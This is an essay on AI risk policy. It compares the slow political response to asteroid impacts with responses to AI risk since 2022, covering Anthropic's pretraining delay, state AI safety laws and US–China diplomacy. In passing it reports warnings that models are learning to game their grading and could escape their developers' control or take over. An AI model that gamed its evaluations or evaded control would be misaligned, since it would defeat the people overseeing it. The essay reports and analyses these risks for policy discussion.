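A few scientists had warned about asteroid impacts since the 1940s, but hardly anyone listened. Researchers who sought money in the 1970s "were greeted in Congress by giggles," as Time put it. The subject became more respectable in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and their colleagues argued that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a rock layer in Italy that was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. Geologists later identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico.

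In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998), an astronomer who took part in many of the events, describes how slowly politicians responded. A NASA workshop assessed the danger in 1981, but its chairman, Gene Shoemaker, never finished the report. In 1990 a House of Representatives committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. The astronomers who worked on detection proposed six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million plus about $10 million a year.

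The work on stopping asteroids went badly. Edward Teller, a veteran nuclear weapons designer, wanted to practice by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb, and the organizers kept reporters out of the main meeting. Critics suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War, and that some astronomers just wanted telescopes. The astronomer Carl Sagan worried that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could push one toward it. The giggle factor therefore came partly from distrust of the people giving the warning and partly from its resemblance to science fiction.

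In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, leaving black spots as large as the Earth that were visible through backyard telescopes. The House committee responded at once. Its text, reproduced in Morrison's *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (1999), asked NASA to catalogue within ten years, as far as practicable, *all* comets and asteroids more than a kilometer wide that cross the Earth's orbit. Shoemaker's team then proposed finding 90% of the asteroids of that size within ten years. But in 1995 NASA advised against starting, for lack of money, and Congress held no hearings on the plan. NASA adopted the 90% goal only in 1998, the year of a false alarm about an asteroid called 1997 XF11 and two hit films about impacts. This history is less direct than Newsweek (2014) suggests when it credits the collision with alarming Congress into paying for a search.

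The search then went well, with about $3 million a year from NASA. Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, report that by 2010 astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth objects over a kilometer wide. But NASA estimates that there are over 25,000 wider than 140 meters, each able to devastate a region, and completing the search for these would take more than 30 years at the pace Mani and her colleagues describe.

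NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 meters wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. A slight push years in advance can be enough, because the Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes. But Mani and colleagues, one of whom was NASA's planetary defense officer, wrote in 2023 that there was still no available way to prevent a large impact.

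The warning system was tested in early 2025, when astronomers calculated that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide, might hit the Earth in December 2032. By mid-February they put the chance at about 3%, but within days further observations had reduced it to almost nothing. The chance rose at first because each observation narrowed the range of possible paths while the Earth was still inside it, then dropped sharply once the range no longer included the Earth.

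### A calculation that works for asteroids

Mani and her colleagues estimate that an asteroid a kilometer wide strikes about once in 700,000 years. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, puts impacts with disastrous global effects at one or two per million years. Suppose such an impact happens once in 500,000 years, and that astronomers have found 95% of the objects and shown them to be harmless. The remaining chance of an impact in any one year is:

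1/500,000 × 0.05 = 1/10,000,000

If an impact happens once in 700,000 years and 90% of the objects have been found, the annual chance of an impact by an undiscovered object is one in seven million, so the result doesn't depend much on which estimates we choose. Morrison used the same reasoning when he told Congress in 2002 that the survey had more than halved the risk of an unforeseen catastrophic impact (SpaceRef, 2002).

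The calculation is limited because astronomers can't always predict an orbit accurately for more than a century or two, and comets can arrive with little warning. The consequences of an impact are also less certain than the odds. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that nobody knows how much damage civilization could take before it collapsed. The one-in-ten-million chance of a large impact is therefore not the chance that civilization ends.

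Neither number in the calculation exists for AI. Scientists use craters and counts of objects in space to estimate how often asteroids strike, but no AI catastrophe has happened from which to estimate a rate. Baum (2019) notes in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* that even a record with no catastrophes would be hard to interpret, because only survivors could have kept it.

The set of AI systems also keeps changing, whereas the asteroids barely change while astronomers count them. Developers keep releasing new systems, and one that passes a safety test may behave differently when somebody gives it new tools. Analysts can still map out how an AI catastrophe might happen and ask experts to estimate how likely each step is. Baum's group has done similar work on nuclear war, using 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. But estimates for AI would depend much more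 on judgment than the asteroid figure does, which leaves more room for honest doubt and for doubt that people are paid to spread.

### Which case is AI more like?

Cost is a better explanation than evidence for why asteroid researchers succeeded sooner. Exxon's scientists could already forecast global warming well by the early 1980s, before NASA had begun its asteroid survey. But one agency could pay for the asteroid search out of a small part of its budget, and no industry stood to lose from it. Some NASA officials and astronomers still resisted, because the search competed with research they preferred. Cutting emissions, by contrast, threatens the main product of some of the world's largest companies and affects almost everyone who heats a home or drives a car.

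The politics of AI are much more like those of global warming than those of asteroids. Powerful companies profit from AI, millions of people find it useful, and a country that restricts it may fear falling behind its rivals. But warnings about AI sound more like warnings about asteroids. The worst outcomes are familiar from films, nobody has lived through one, and many people suspect that the experts who warn about them want money or attention.

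The resemblance also depends on what governments try to do. Paying for safety research or independent testing is closer to the asteroid survey, because it costs relatively little and leaves companies free to sell their products. Limits on how powerful a system a company may build are closer to emissions cuts, and we should expect similar resistance. A frightening accident might help, as the comet did in 1994, especially if a plan is ready. But a company whose AI caused an accident would have a financial reason to dispute what the accident meant, and nobody had such a reason to deny the black spots on Jupiter.

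## Have the chapter's four lessons held for AI since 2022?

The chapter came out in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baum et al. couldn't have fitted their lessons to the AI boom that followed, so later events can test them. But some of the lessons are worded so cautiously that almost nothing could contradict them.

### Grave warnings and a six-week delay

The first lesson is that extreme severity may not be enough to make people act. Severe warnings about AI have become common. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he means that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and even the US president would be as helpless against them as a private citizen against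 the US military. According to Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, Christiano fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, a week later, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, because "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that if a company slowed down later for safety, someone could steal its methods and race ahead. He thought fixing the security would take months, possibly six to 12.

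In July, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November, its forecasters concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They relied partly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

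Anthropic did respond to the danger. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

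Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working on better methods while the big training run waits. Lifland expects more from a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) also modeled such a waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

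| Measure | Estimate by | What it would postpone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
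| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up. Lifland also wants a full pause in AI research and says the uncertainty is high.

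Counting days of lost capability is also a little unfair to Anthropic, which wanted the time for security and alignment. Christiano's main demand was better security, and six weeks is about a quarter of the shorter period he thought companies might need. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees so that they can check its safety practices.

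The first lesson has held, but it was almost certain to, because a single case of inaction is enough to confirm it. The response to Christiano is also an ambiguous example, because he admits that few people share his view. People who think a takeover is very unlikely can see no reason to stop even if they take its severity seriously.

A more precise version is that, without a serious accident, no leading developer will give up more time than its lead over its nearest rival. Anthropic's six weeks fit this prediction. If any company stopped for a year on its own, the prediction would be wrong.

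### Companies that describe the danger themselves

The second lesson is that incentives and outlook shape how people see a risk. ExxonMobil's executives played down the danger of their product, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has emphasized the danger of his. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the long warning he published in January 2026. Anthropic trained new models and sold shares to the public that same year.

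Amodei explains that the danger depends on how people build AI. He was a biologist before he moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research, and he worked on AI's risks before Anthropic existed. He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely.

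Anthropic's critics think its warnings serve its business. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized and published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The share sale raised over $81 billion. The statement's signers accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

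Constantin (2026) sets out the nonprofit's more specific charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*: Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and in February dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. Dropping them makes it harder to take the company's warnings as sincere, because those promises would have cost it most when its models became most dangerous.

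The November delay is evidence to the contrary, since no law required it, although Lifland estimates that it slowed progress only slightly. But Amodei could believe everything he says about the danger and still have a financial reason to prefer the remedies that let Anthropic keep building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

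Some of the critics also have commercial interests. One signer co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that anyone can download, and another runs a rival AI company. The second lesson applies to them as much as to Anthropic, although their motives don't make the charges false.

Money explains less about why independent researchers disagree. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of change will be limited more by how slowly people and organizations adapt than by AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI could suggest new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them. They therefore give less weight to slowing AI down and more to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm that isn't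 prevented.

They also read the evidence on self-improvement differently. In a test of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't contradict this result, because AI could speed up a company's engineering while still being poor at original research. But someone who expects runaway self-improvement will find METR's estimate more striking than the rejected papers, and someone who expects bottlenecks will find the opposite.

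Kapoor and colleagues also note that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both believe superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. People with opposite incentives can therefore have the same outlook, so it is right that the lesson lists incentives and outlook separately.

The second lesson has mostly held, though not in the way the fossil fuel case would suggest. Incentives haven't stopped Amodei from seeing a danger, but they may influence which remedies he supports. We could test this by comparing the remedies that AI companies support with those favored by equally worried people who don't sell AI. The AI Futures Project wants a pause and an international deal, whereas Amodei wants rules under which development continues. We would expect this difference if the lesson is right, but Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small would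 also explain it.

### What it cost to win support for state laws

The third lesson is that success often depends on the support of people who stand to lose. American states have tested this lesson several times, beginning with California's 2024 bill SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have made developers liable for catastrophes they had failed to take reasonable care to prevent.

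OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

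A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to be open about what they do. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The legislature had passed a version that barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. But a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors.

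Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in New York and California.

| Bill | State of play in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, means of shutting a model down, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
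| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

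The laws that passed are weaker than SB 1047 in one important respect. To win support, California and New York dropped the earlier bills' ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, the provision most likely to stop a company from releasing a product. The duties they enacted are much less burdensome, especially for companies that had already published their own safety frameworks.

But the loss may be temporary. California dropped outside audits when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53, and Illinois adopted them less than a year after Newsom signed the weaker law. A modest law can give regulators information and experience that make the next one easier to pass.

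AI regulation can pass without the agreement of everyone likely to lose from it. SB 53 became law although OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and SB 1047 failed although Anthropic had come to view it favorably. In each case the governor made the final decision. Company support may have mattered mainly because it gave Newsom and Hochul an answer to the complaint that regulation would drive the industry away.

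### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has also tried to write the rules itself. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

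Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies periodically. The companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would then decide whether to stop the model (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*). The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California and New York.

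Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that a weak federal law could prevent a stronger one later. Anthropic replied that the bill contained policies it had advocated publicly since June. After the backlash, it admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

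Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published proposals that went further than the draft in some ways. He called for mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license, whereas the draft would only have required evaluators to register. He also wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. Lifland supports both measures, though he expects disagreement about when officials should use the blocking power. The timing suggests that critics can push a friendly company toward stronger rules, although Amodei may have been planning the proposals before the leak.

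The third lesson is the best supported of the four, but it is partly circular. A law that demands little of companies will attract their support and also pass more easily, so their support may not be why it passed. We could separate the two explanations with a law that took something valuable from the leading developers. The lesson implies that such a law would fail if most of them fought it. A vote in Congress on the FRONTIER Act could provide a test if the largest companies oppose the bill.

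### Antitrust law, China and diplomacy

According to the fourth lesson, wider social and political conditions shape both risks and responses. A lawsuit about slowing AI development is a good example because it relies on a law with a quite different purpose. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower development.

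American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and courts are wary of accepting safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. An AI company can still pause alone, as Anthropic did, because the ban covers only agreements, but a company that does so risks losing its lead.

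Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, so antitrust law affects one of the more plausible routes to a pause. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

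Rivalry with China has a less predictable effect, because people draw opposite conclusions from it. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and cites the rivalry in arguing against a pause and for continued export controls. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's argument that American companies should halt work on algorithms because China could steal the results. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

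The Chinese government may be more open to such a deal than it was. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay that describes frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and an uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence as a possible threat to human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). But an essay does not commit the government to anything, and officials could publish one to slow down their rivals.

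So far the two governments have agreed on a much smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up with China. Britain wants a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September.

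All of this is consistent with the fourth lesson, but so would have been a treaty between the United States and China in 2023, or a refusal to talk at all, so the lesson can't be used to predict events. It is still a useful reminder to look beyond AI policy, for instance at antitrust law.

A testable version of the lesson would link a specific condition to a specific outcome. For example, we might predict that as long as the United States and China both think they can win the AI race, they will accept only measures that don't reduce either side's capabilities. The hotline and the subjects Burnham has listed for the compact are consistent with this prediction. A treaty that capped the computing power either country could use to train a model would count against it, unless one of them had already given up the race.
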